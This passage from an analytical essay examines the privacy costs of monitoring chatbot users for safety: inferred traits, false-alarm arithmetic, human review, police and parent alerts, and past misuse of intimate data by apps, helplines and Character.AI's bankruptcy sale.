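Wrong guesses about age are easier to discover than most. An adult wrongly placed in the teen version gets an email and notices that some features are missing. A minor mistaken for an adult gets no such notice and has little reason to complain. If a monitor wrongly infers depression and adds it to a risk score, the user may never learn of the guess and so have no chance to correct it.

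A record of a user's traits takes very little effort to create. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) used one short instruction to have a model, Kimi, label a user's age, gender, English proficiency, education, marital status, race and religion from a single conversation. The instruction required a choice in every category, with no "unknown" option. The choices for religion were Christian, Jewish, Muslim or no affiliation, so the model had to mislabel any Hindu user. Requiring a choice was reasonable for comparing the labels with survey answers, but a company that copied the method would record guesses as if they were facts.

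Users can't prevent these inferences just by not mentioning an illness, because it can also show in things they can hardly avoid, such as sleeping badly, asking about side effects or using the chatbot at 3 a.m.

### Unequal errors between groups

A model with a low average error rate can still have a high one for a particular group. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, the model needed on average 21% of a man's messages to settle on the right gender, but 37% of a woman's. A monitor that relied on gender would therefore be wrong about women for longer. Lee cites an audit by Berman and colleagues (2025) that found large gaps by race and gender in how accurately eleven models attributed quotations.

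Women may also be more exposed to errors because more of their health chats are about dependents. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that 11% of women's health conversations in Nigeria concerned a child or other dependent, compared with 1% of men's. The figures were 9% and 4% in Pakistan, 6% and 1% in Brazil, and 3% for both in India. If a monitor attributes every illness in a chat to the user, it will add more false diagnoses to women's profiles in three of those four countries. Age prediction could similarly mistake a parent helping with homework for a child.

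OpenAI's signals could disadvantage other adults too, such as university students, people who work at night and people with learning disabilities. This is speculation, because OpenAI hasn't released error rates by group. Correcting an error is also harder for some people. Someone without an accepted ID depends on the selfie, which may not help an adult who looks 16.

### When traits should change the judgment

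A monitor that has no information about a user effectively treats them as an average adult, an assumption that is least accurate for the people who most need protection. For example, diet advice that suits most adults can harm a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's judge rated many more health conversations as risky when it was given facts from earlier chats.

The case for inferring age is stronger than for any other trait. OpenAI cites research on how teenagers differ from adults in impulse control, sensitivity to peers and risk perception. Asking users their age isn't enough, because a 13-year-old who wants the adult version can enter a false date of birth. The system also needs to infer only whether someone is under 18, and the user can see the result and challenge it. It's much harder to justify a safety monitor guessing a user's religion or race.

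A company could also avoid guessing a user's age when it makes no difference. Zhang and colleagues decide whether age matters separately, before any inference, and a mention of school or an emotional remark isn't enough to justify a guess. After they revised the instructions, their system recognised 86% of the requests that justified an age check, up from 72%. They argue that an inferred age should never trigger a high-stakes action by itself, and that uncertain cases need human review and a way to appeal.

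Even a correctly inferred trait can distort a judgment. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a study by Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) of more than 1.7 million model outputs, which kept the medical facts of each case the same and varied only the description of the patient's identity. That description alone changed how urgent the models rated the case, which tests they recommended and whether they suggested a referral. A patient's age or sex can be a good medical reason for different advice, but race or income rarely is. The cases were artificial, so the study doesn't show how often this affects real patients.

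Labels don't always have such an effect, as Naseem and colleagues found with older models' safety ratings. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), most differences in answers between age groups were small. But in one dataset, the difference between middle-aged and older users reversed depending on whether the user stated their age or the model had to infer it from an earlier conversation. A monitor could therefore treat the same person differently depending on how it learned their age.

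Companies can test how a user's traits affect a monitor's flags by running it twice on the same conversations, changing only one label, such as age or race. If a question about fasting is flagged when the user is 15 but not when the user is 45, the monitor is probably working as intended. If the flag depends on the user's race, the company should remove race from the monitor's input and check whether the monitor still infers it from the text.

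## Human review, false alarms and reports to police or parents

A monitor's wrong guess about a user does little harm if no person sees it. It does more harm when an employee reads the chat to check it, and much more when a police officer or a parent hears about it. At each of these steps, someone has to decide whether the monitor was right, usually without being able to ask the user.

### From a flag to a phone call

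In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material but weren't yet searching chats for signs of self-harm, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* article reprinted by Khaleej Times. By August, OpenAI had a small team reading chats in which users seemed to be planning to hurt others.

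In April 2026, OpenAI described a fuller process in which software flags a chat or an account and a trained reviewer assesses it in context. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation that leads to a ban, or pass the case on for a deeper investigation that rates the risk against structured criteria. Only a limited subset of cases reaches that investigation.

| Action | When OpenAI takes it | What others learn |
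|---|---|---|
| Helpline details in the chat | The user expresses suicidal intent | Nothing |
| Ban | The user breaks the rules badly enough, for example by planning violence | Usually nothing |
| Report to the police | The chats indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | Not specified |
| Alert to a parent about distress | A teenager whose account is linked to a parent's shows possible signs of acute distress | Only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe, without access to the chats |
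| Alert to a parent about a ban | OpenAI deactivates a linked teenager's account over violence (since July 2026) | That the account is gone, and why |
| Alert to a trusted contact | An adult who has named a contact may need support (planned as of April 2026) | That the adult may need support |

The threshold for reporting a user to the police is looser than it sounds, because OpenAI calls its criteria flexible and the user doesn't have to mention a target, a means or a time. That is sensible, since few attackers would spell out such details. But it also means that reviewers have to judge whether violence is imminent without knowing when it is supposed to happen, and two careful reviewers could easily disagree.

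The rule is different for self-harm. In *Helping people when they need it most*, from August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. This rule is defensible for adults, because a police visit can frighten someone in crisis and few of the people who mention suicide to a chatbot in a given week are about to act.

Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to appeal a report to the police. It's hard to see how such an appeal would work, because the police would already have read the report.

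Reports of child sexual abuse material go through a separate channel and are much more numerous. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports, in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. Much of this detection can rely on image matching, which needs no context.

### The people who read flagged chats

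The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. One woman, Sarah, used to feel that she was reading people's diaries for a living.

By a rough estimate, a tiny group of reviewers would fall behind. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million users, that is more than 1.35 million people a week, according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). If a reviewer spent five minutes on each person, OpenAI would need about 2,800 full-time reviewers, not counting the time spent on false alarms or chats about violence.

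Software has to handle most of these conversations alone, which is good for privacy. Late review is the worst case, because a reviewer who opens a chat a week after the crisis still reads the user's secrets but can no longer do much to help. The company can shorten the review queue by hiring more reviewers, which means more users have their chats read, or by sending reviewers fewer harmless chats.

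Safety reviewers aren't the only readers, either. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports that people also read users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models.

### The arithmetic of rare threats

Suppose ten of a million chats contain a real threat, and a monitor catches nine of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. That rate would be excellent compared with the monitors tested so far, but it would still produce about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

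If context cuts the false alarms tenfold, to about 100, and the monitor still catches nine threats, about 8% of the flags are real. The numbers are invented to show how the calculation works, and no company has published the figures needed to replace them with real ones.

The difference matters even more after human review, because reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they are right 95% of the time.

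| | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Harmless chats flagged | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| Real threats that reviewers pass on | 8 or 9 | 8 or 9 |
| Harmless chats that reviewers pass on | about 50 | about 5 |
| Share of passed-on cases that are real | about 15% | about 63% |

Without context, most of the people reviewers pass on for investigation are harmless, even though the monitor and the reviewers both look very accurate. The 95% figure for reviewers may also be too high. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether ChatGPT's replies in mental-health conversations were acceptable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Spotting a threat is a different task, but probably not much easier.

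OpenAI concedes in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of dangerous conversations.

Giving automated monitors more context can therefore reduce the number of chats that human reviewers read. In the example, a stranger opens the chats of about 900 fewer harmless users. This is the best privacy argument for providing more context, but it has several weak points.

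If the context is each user's history, software must search a million histories to spare those 900 people human review, or about 1,100 histories for each person spared. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse it is to be read by a person than by a machine. Many users would probably accept it if the software kept nothing, and fewer would if it kept a million summaries. The company could instead look up a user's history only after a first flag, which would involve about 1,000 people, but it would then miss the tenth threat, whose message looked harmless by itself.

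Reviewers might not read less in total, even though far fewer people are exposed, because they would read much more from each person. A reviewer who used to read one chat per flag might now read the flagged chat and nine earlier ones. Even if flags fell from 1,009 to about 109, reviewers would read roughly 1,090 chats, up from 1,009.

The company also decides how to use the improvement. It could lower the threshold until the monitor again raises 1,000 flags, keeping its reviewers just as busy. That might catch the tenth threat, which is a good reason to do it, but users would get none of the promised privacy.

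Most importantly, the tenfold cut is an assumption. In the jailbreak test described earlier, reading the previous messages cut false alarms by a little more than half. At that rate, the example would still have nearly 500 false alarms, and about 2% of flags would be real. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's judge gave more high-risk ratings once it had a profile, and a monitor that behaved the same way would send more chats to human readers with a profile than without one.

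OpenAI reports that safety summaries improved safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. These gains are impressive, but they don't show how often the system raises false alarms, because they were measured in dangerous conversations and a false-alarm rate has to be measured in harmless ones. The summaries also scored 4.34 out of 5 for factuality. That may be good enough for adjusting the tone of a reply, but a reviewer deciding whether to call the police should read the original messages.

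### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

The strongest case for reporting more users is the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The attacker killed two members of her family, then five children and a teacher at a school, and injured 27 other people. An investigation by *Mother Jones* found that she had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months (summarised in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*).

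OpenAI's monitoring flagged a user's chats, and employees discussed them and whether to tell the police. The company's leaders decided only to ban her, and she opened another account.

More context for the monitor probably wouldn't have changed this, because the monitor had already found her. People made the decision that mattered, which was where to set the threshold. The case does support adding one kind of context, a link between a banned user's old and new accounts. OpenAI says it now bans a user's other accounts and takes steps to stop them opening new ones. To do that, it has to keep something that identifies a banned person, but it doesn't need to read everyone else's history.

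Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other users described violence in similar detail around the same time and never hurt anyone. If there were five, reporting each one would clearly have been worthwhile, but if there were fifty thousand, the police would have had as many cases to sort through as OpenAI's reviewers and might well have missed her too. A police visit might not have prevented the attack, though it would have given them a chance to.

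Lawsuits are likely to push companies towards reporting more users. According to Harrison Dupré, OpenAI faces 37 lawsuits from affected families and another from the province of British Columbia. A company can lose a fortune if it misses an attacker but very little if it reports someone needlessly, because the harm falls on the user the police visit. A company that only followed its own interests would therefore report far too many people. Publishing error rates or penalizing careless reports would reduce this incentive a little.

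### The Florida arrest

In October 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman who had allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) relays a report by WINK News, a local broadcaster, that Anthropic's software flagged her chats, an employee read them and judged the threat credible, and the company informed the police. She faces a charge of making a written threat, a second-degree felony. The sheriff said she had admitted to using Claude like a diary.

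Wilkins quotes no statement from Anthropic, so this account of what happened inside the company comes from the broadcaster and the sheriff. It leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the decision, such as how specific the plan was, whether she had a gun, and how much of her earlier conversation the employee read.

We can't tell from the charge whether the arrest was a success or a false alarm. Anthropic may have saved lives if she meant what she wrote, but if she was venting into what she took for a diary, she faces a felony charge for words she didn't expect any person to see. Unlike someone who sends a threat to a sheriff to frighten him, someone who writes the same sentence in a diary hasn't threatened anybody, though the sentence can still be good evidence of a plan.

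Nobody can know what someone who was arrested would have done if left alone, so companies and police will tend to count every arrest as an attack prevented. A fairer test would be whether investigators afterwards found evidence such as a weapon, a map or a previous attempt.

### Two hundred referrals without a breakdown

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, or roughly one for every 4.5 million weekly users. A typical user is therefore extremely unlikely to be referred.

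OpenAI now seems to volunteer information to the police more often than governments demand the content of users' chats. In the first half of 2026, it received 146 government requests for chat content and 28 emergency requests. The comparison is rough because one request can cover several accounts and the figures cover different periods.

Rijo notes that OpenAI didn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a threat to a specific person, or how many led to an arrest. It also gave no figure from an earlier quarter for comparison. OpenAI still wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports as support.

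One report is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. According to the authorities, he spent two months telling ChatGPT how he planned to murder his son, who is eight, and to attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and left on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. That puts his arrest around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the third quarter began, and it can't be one of the 200. The other report is about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

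The farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave the police only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that's true, the police had less context than the monitor. A sentence like "then I'd do it at night" can be a confession or part of a story, depending on the chatbot's previous message. A company that justifies reading whole conversations by saying that single messages mislead should also give the police the whole exchange, or at least enough of it that they aren't misled. This would disclose more of the chat, but in this case the user would probably want that.

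The safety reports that OpenAI has promised from 2027 may not fill these gaps. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to publishing bans, referrals by country or the number of chats it ends automatically. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals in which the police found a real danger. Without it, readers can't tell whether 200 referrals prevented 200 attacks, or prevented a few and led to many frightening police visits to people who posed no danger.

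### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

It is often better to tell a parent than a police officer, and there is a stronger case for overriding a child's wishes than an adult's. However, an alert to a parent only helps if the parent receives it.

In 2026, before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, Common Sense Media, the US group behind the Youth AI Safety Institute, tested alerts to parents. Its testers used some accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent's account, and others registered to 17-year-olds without a link. According to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, teenagers without a linked parent get the teen version, but nobody receives alerts. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product failed in five key areas. That month, Chakarian covered the failure of the alerts for the *Los Angeles Times* in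 *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*.

An alert can fail because the classifier misses the conversation, the reviewer decides that it isn't serious, or both judge it correctly but too late. Testers outside the company see only that no alert arrived. A reviewer may also have realised that the testers' teenager was invented, which would make alerts seem less reliable in the test than in real use. Still, a parent who has linked the accounts will reasonably take the lack of an alert as good news, so an alert system that often fails may be worse than none. Education Week (2025) quoted one chatbot company defending itself against an earlier Common Sense Media test by citing its "industry-leading parental notifications".

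When an alert is missed, the teenager also loses privacy without getting help, since the software has scanned the chat and a reviewer may have read it.

Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* reports that OpenAI will expand its alerts to linked parents to cover conversations involving disordered eating as well as self-harm. If the user who asked about fasting were 15, a parent might get a message, but an adult who typed the same words would not trigger one. "Involving disordered eating" also seems to be a lower threshold than acute distress. A girl in recovery who asks how to cope with a school lunch could trigger an alert, and might decide to ask somewhere else next time.

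Some teenagers have good reason to fear an alert to their parents. A boy may be desperate because his father hits him, and even from a message with no details, the father would learn that his son has been talking. OpenAI promises to share only necessary information, which can keep embarrassing details private but can't protect a teenager whose parent is the danger. A reviewer who has read the conversation can catch this, which is one of the better arguments for having a person check before an alert goes out.

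Adults can avoid the problem by choosing the recipient themselves. The trusted contact that OpenAI planned in April 2026 is the easiest form of disclosure to justify, because the user agrees to it in advance and can pick, for example, a sister rather than a husband. It will mostly help people who already have someone they are willing to tell, since those who hide their thoughts from everyone are the least likely to name a contact.

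### Whether people stop confiding

Sophie Rottenberg was one of those people. NPR reports that the 29-year-old told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She later died. Her chats were the only place anyone could have seen the danger, and OpenAI was not monitoring them at the time.

A monitor with a duty to call someone might have saved her. But she might have kept this information from a chatbot with that duty, as she did from her therapist, whose job was to act on it.

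Studies of other settings suggest that people can hold back when they think someone may be watching. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance, although reading the articles was legal and hardly anyone had reason to expect trouble for it. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had people answer personal questions from an animated on-screen interviewer. Those who believed a computer ran it were less afraid to disclose things, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person controlled it.

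Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber (2020) asked therapy patients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Many feared practical consequences, especially being hospitalized against their will.

None of these studies involved a chatbot company. Wikipedia readers could easily avoid surveillance by not reading an article, and they lost little by it, but someone awake at 3 a.m. with nobody to call may keep typing regardless of what the privacy policy allows. The patients are the best guide because they were at risk and had something to lose, but all of them had concealed their thoughts, so the study can't show how common concealment is. The findings suggest that human readers and forced interventions deter people more than software does, but they don't show how many chatbot users would stop confiding.

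There is little direct evidence on whether the possibility of being reported stops people from confiding in chatbots. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the anger after OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might report users to the police, but anger online is a poor measure of what people later type in private. Two months after the disclosure, OpenAI published its estimate that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so the news clearly hadn't stopped everyone from sharing such thoughts. There is no comparable figure from before the disclosure, though, and many users probably never heard about it. More than a year later, the Florida woman apparently didn't know that employees could read her chats.

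Even a modest drop in the number of people who confide in a chatbot could cancel the benefit of context. Suppose that reading older chats lets a monitor catch nine in ten of the people at risk who confide in a chatbot, up from eight in ten. If one in nine of them stops confiding because older chats are read, the monitor catches no more people than before. Those who stop also lose the helpline banner and whatever comfort the conversation gave them.

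Some deterrence is welcome for people who plan to hurt others, because an attacker who avoids chatbots for fear of the police gets no help with the planning, though he also leaves no warning. A suicidal person who avoids them only becomes harder to reach. This is a good reason to keep the two kinds of monitoring separate and to tell users so. The chat window could say that a person may read threats against others and report them, but that the company won't send the police to an adult who talks about suicide. That would probably reassure many of the people who most need to talk. The company would then have to keep its promise even when breaking it seems right.

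## What mental-health apps and chatbot companies did with intimate data

Some organisations that hold intimate data have broken their promises about how they would use it, or quietly rewritten them. Mental-health apps and helplines have the longest record, because people confided in them well before ChatGPT existed. Most of the known cases involve advertising or product development, not safety. They are still relevant to monitoring because they involve secondary use of data, often data that people gave to get help.

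### How an audit works

A privacy policy describes only what a company says it does with data. To see what an app does, auditors install it on their own phone and route the phone's traffic through a computer that poses as the server at the other end. The computer decrypts each message, copies it and sends it on, so the app works normally. The auditors use the app as a patient might, list every recipient of the data, and compare the list with the policy.

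Huckvale, Torous and Larsen (2019) examined 36 free apps in *Assessment of the Data Sharing and Privacy Practices of Smartphone Apps*. In January 2018 they searched the US and Australian app stores for "depression" and "smoking cessation" and kept the first ten results of each search, minus duplicates.

| What the auditors found | Apps, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The app sent data to its own developer | 12 |
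| The app sent data to at least one third party | 33 |
| – and its privacy policy disclosed this | 16 |
| – and its policy didn't mention it | 5 |
| – and its policy said it wouldn't happen | 3 |
| – and it had no policy | 9 |

Google and Facebook were the main recipients, and 29 apps sent data to one or both. According to the paper's results, 17 of the 29 disclosed this, but according to its abstract, only 12 did so accurately. Either way, many users had no way of knowing. False policies were much rarer than missing policies or ones that didn't mention the sharing.

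Only two apps passed on health information that users had entered, one from a health diary and the other about substance use. Far more often, an app sent an advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same phone across different apps. If that code arrives with the name of a depression app, the recipient can infer that the phone's owner may be depressed. Huckvale and colleagues did not test whether advertisers used the data this way.

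*Smartphones in mental health*, a review, cites an audit by Grundy and colleagues of 24 popular apps about prescription medicines. Nineteen of the apps shared data with a total of 55 third parties, which could pass it to 216 more.

These figures predate Apple's requirement that apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps, so the share would probably be lower today. Newer products aren't necessarily better, though. In 2024 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, reviewed 11 romantic AI chatbots. Ten either said they sold data or shared it for purposes such as targeted advertising, or gave too little information to rule this out. Mozilla also counted an average of 2,663 trackers per minute of use, but one app, with 24,354, accounted for most of that.

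Traffic audits can't show what a company does with data after receiving it. This matters more for chatbots than for mood diaries, because a chatbot app has to send the whole conversation to the company that runs it. Auditors would see a proper transmission, but not whether the company later showed the chat to a contractor, gave it to a court or sold it. Outsiders depend on regulators, leaks and court filings to learn about those uses.

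### BetterHelp and Cerebral

The sign-up questionnaire for BetterHelp, an online counselling service, asks about topics such as depression, suicidal thoughts and medication. The company repeatedly promised during sign-up to use the answers only for limited purposes, such as providing counselling. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), BetterHelp then gave customers' email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. BetterHelp told Facebook which customers had been in therapy before, so that Facebook could find similar people and show them BetterHelp's advertisements. The FTC also said that BetterHelp put no limits on what the recipients could do with the data.

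The FTC announced a settlement with BetterHelp in March 2023 and made it final that July. BetterHelp had to pay $7.8 million in partial refunds. The order also bans it from sharing health data for advertising. BetterHelp must tell those who already received the data to delete it, and must follow a schedule for deleting its own records. The company said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing (Fortune, 2023).

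The $7.8 million payment was small compared with what the company stood to gain. The FTC says the Facebook campaign brought in tens of thousands of paying customers. Even 20,000 customers paying $60 a week each would cover that amount in less than seven weeks.

Cerebral, which offers therapy and psychiatric medication online, agreed in April 2024 to pay more than $7 million to settle FTC charges. The FTC alleged that tracking tools on Cerebral's website and apps had sent data about nearly 3.2 million people, including medical and prescription histories, to companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. Cerebral had also mailed more than 6,000 patients postcards, without envelopes, that appeared to reveal their treatment. The settlement included a $10 million civil penalty, but the FTC suspended all but $2 million of it because Cerebral couldn't pay the full amount.

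Both companies shared data because it helped them find customers. A company has no such reason to share data from a safety monitor, so these two cases are a poor guide to how often that data will leak. The next case is closer to safety monitoring, because the organisation was a charity that used its data to save lives.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is a US non-profit whose trained volunteers answer text messages from people in crisis. It took unusual care with its data, stripping names and other identifying details from conversations before sharing them and setting up a committee of outside academics to vet research proposals. Even so, conversations about suicide and self-harm ended up in customer-service software.

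Reierson (2024) reconstructed the early events in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”*. He is a former volunteer, so his messages are in the data.

- From February 2016 to July 2017, the helpline's website told researchers that it would never share data for commercial use. It added: "Never ever ever."
- By 29 July 2017, that language had gone from the site.
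- On 16 November 2017, a for-profit company called Loris.ai came into existence. The same person was chief executive of both organisations.
- On 10 January 2018, Loris obtained a licence to use the helpline's de-identified conversations.
- In March 2018, Loris launched its website and offered a test version of its customer-service software.

In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), danah boyd, a founding board member, recalls that the board turned down all the insurers and many other groups that wanted the helpline's data. But the helpline needed a steadier income than donations, and its volunteers kept saying that their training in calming people was useful at work. The board therefore let the founder start a company, Loris, to teach those skills to businesses, and the helpline kept a significant share in it. The contract copied the one for researchers and gave Loris controlled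 access to scrubbed data, solely to build models for training. At the time, boyd thought that if more people learned these skills, fewer might need a crisis line.

The BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reports that by 2021 Loris was selling an AI chat tool that helped customer-service agents read a customer's mood, and was advertising that its intelligence came from nearly 200 million messages. So the purpose had shifted at least twice, from helping texters to training office workers, and then to handling annoyed customers.

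*Politico* reported on 28 January 2022 that the helpline Crisis Text Line was sharing conversation data with Loris, an AI company. The helpline's first response, *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*, defended the sharing by saying the data was anonymous. It also quoted the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US watchdog, which had once called the helpline "a model steward of personal data". The watchdog replied that its praise came from a discussion about sharing data with academics, not from a technical review, according to The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022). On 31 January the helpline stopped sharing data with Loris and asked it to delete what it had.

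Anonymity was a serious defence. The software removed names, addresses, city names, phone numbers and social media handles. According to boyd, someone might still identify a texter from what was left, but the contracts with researchers explicitly forbade trying. Many people, however, objected to the purpose the data was used for, which removing these details does not change. Eysenbach (2025) suggests in the journal editorial *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* that the cardinal mistake was to promise that no commercial company would get the data and then change course. The ethics committee apparently had no say in the change.

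The helpline also relied on consent through its terms of service, which it links to in an automatic reply to each person's first message. Hardly anyone about to hurt themselves will stop to read them. boyd, who assumed from the start that no one would, writes that terms of service are not consent.

The same archive also had a much better use, and this is the detail that matters most for safety monitoring. The helpline says that data from more than 200 million messages informs an algorithm that is 86% effective at identifying texters at imminent risk, so that volunteers can answer them sooner. (It doesn't say what the 86% measures or give a false-alarm rate.) This algorithm is a safety monitor, and it too relies on secondary use. In boyd's view, it would have been unethical not to learn from past conversations to train counsellors. Most texters would probably agree, since someone who survived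 a terrible night is likely to be glad if their messages help the next person. But the archive used for triage also made Loris possible.

In *Response From Crisis Text Line*, Trujillo (2025), the helpline's chief executive, writes that Loris accessed no data after early 2020, that the helpline required Loris to return or delete everything it had received, and that the helpline never made money from the arrangement. None of its statements mentions the models Loris had already built, and deleting the transcripts wouldn't remove what those models had learned from them.

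### Contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies

In September 2026, Cox reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and critique the replies. The contractors look for faults such as flattery, condescension and "AI-speak". Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) adds that separate teams look for threats and self-harm.

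The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI first runs a filter to remove personal information, though it admits that sensitive details can get through. But above the prompt, the contractors can see a summary of ChatGPT's memories of the user (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). The summary sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for before and where they may live.

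That summary works much like a user profile. ChatGPT's memory is meant to give the user better answers, but here a stranger sees a version of it while checking whether a reply sounds condescending. Several ordinary facts about someone's work, hobbies and region can identify them even without a name. Neither Cox nor Constantin reports that contractors see safety summaries or flags, and OpenAI may well keep those separate. But the case shows that context a company attaches to a conversation for one purpose can stay attached when the conversation is used for another.

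Other companies do similar work. Anthropic told Cox's outlet, 404 Media, that it uses human review to improve its models, but only for users who have opted in. Meta told Fortune (2025) that contractors on projects to personalise its AI may see certain personal information, in line with its published policies.

Two ChatGPT users have since filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their chats were, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI's help pages mention human review, so the case may depend on whether disclosing it there was enough.

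### Chats as evidence in court

A company can also lose control of the conversations it stores without doing anything wrong. The *New York Times* is suing OpenAI over copyright, and in May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted (Mink, 2025, *OpenAI's big privacy problem*). The order stopped applying to new chats that September. The newspaper then demanded 20 million conversations as evidence. OpenAI objected on its users' behalf in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), though it also had an interest in keeping evidence from its opponent. In January 2026 a judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over de-identified copies.

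The users had no part in this lawsuit, which was about newspaper articles. Because of it, someone who deleted a conversation about an affair in June 2025, expecting it to be gone within a month, was mistaken.

TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* summarises a *Washington Post* review that found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. In one, a teenager sued Meta and other social media companies over harm to his mental health, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. It included a question about what his father had meant by a remark about the settlement money. Police often find such chats on a suspect's phone, so deleting the company's copy would not always keep them from police.

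### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI runs chatbots that play characters, from film heroes to pretend therapists. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and put its platform, AI models and user data up for sale.

Eventually, 42 state attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI chats. According to a press release from California's attorney general, which appears in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the sale covered chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat was linked to a user's profile, and the data included the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged.

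Those scores are the most direct evidence that a company can put safety data up for sale like anything else it owns. They were for sale regardless of how well the company had calculated them. A risk score can help a company protect someone, but a buyer with other intentions could use a list of scores to find the customers who were in the worst state.

Users had reason to expect otherwise. The attorneys general quote the company's privacy policy as saying "we do not sell personal information". Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, reports that a "therapist" character told testers that whatever they shared would stay between the two of them. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the company replied that its policy already allowed it to transfer data in a sale. Both positions could be right,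 because privacy policies often promise not to sell data but make an exception for selling the whole company. Few users would notice the exception. In the 2018 audit, only 3 of the 25 apps with a privacy policy explained what would happen to personal data after a takeover or closure.

The only bidder disclosed in November was a company set up a day before Character.AI chose it, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). The company's backers were anonymous, and it offered $10 million. North Carolina's attorney general said the court ordered a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge, to review any sale of user data (cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale*, 2026).

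In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The bid covers the entire platform and works out to about $1.50 per US account. The buyer will receive user data, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

The exception for minors is an improvement, and the objections probably helped to bring it about. But it protects only users the company knows are minors, so the data of a 14-year-old who signed up as an adult may still be sold unless the company has worked out their age. The company could also have avoided much of the problem by deleting minors' old chats. It stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats in 2025, as Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, but it still had their old ones a year later.

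### Whether logs, deadlines and contracts can bind later use

These cases are known because they went wrong, and nobody counts the organisations that kept their word, so it would be unfair to conclude that companies will misuse whatever a safety monitor collects. The audits' 92% figure doesn't apply to safety monitoring either, because they measured sharing for advertising and analytics. A company can run a safety monitor without sharing data with outsiders, and it has a strong reason not to publicise how many of its users are in danger.

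As in these cases, a promise about how safety-monitoring data will be used depends on people who may not have made it. At Crisis Text Line the board changed its mind, at OpenAI a judge intervened, and Character.AI ran out of money. A company that starts monitoring chats with the best intentions can't rule out any of these.

Defenders of monitoring can reply that a company doesn't have to rely on good intentions, because it can log everyone who opens a chat, delete data by a deadline and sign contracts that restrict later use. The cases provide a rough test of each safeguard.

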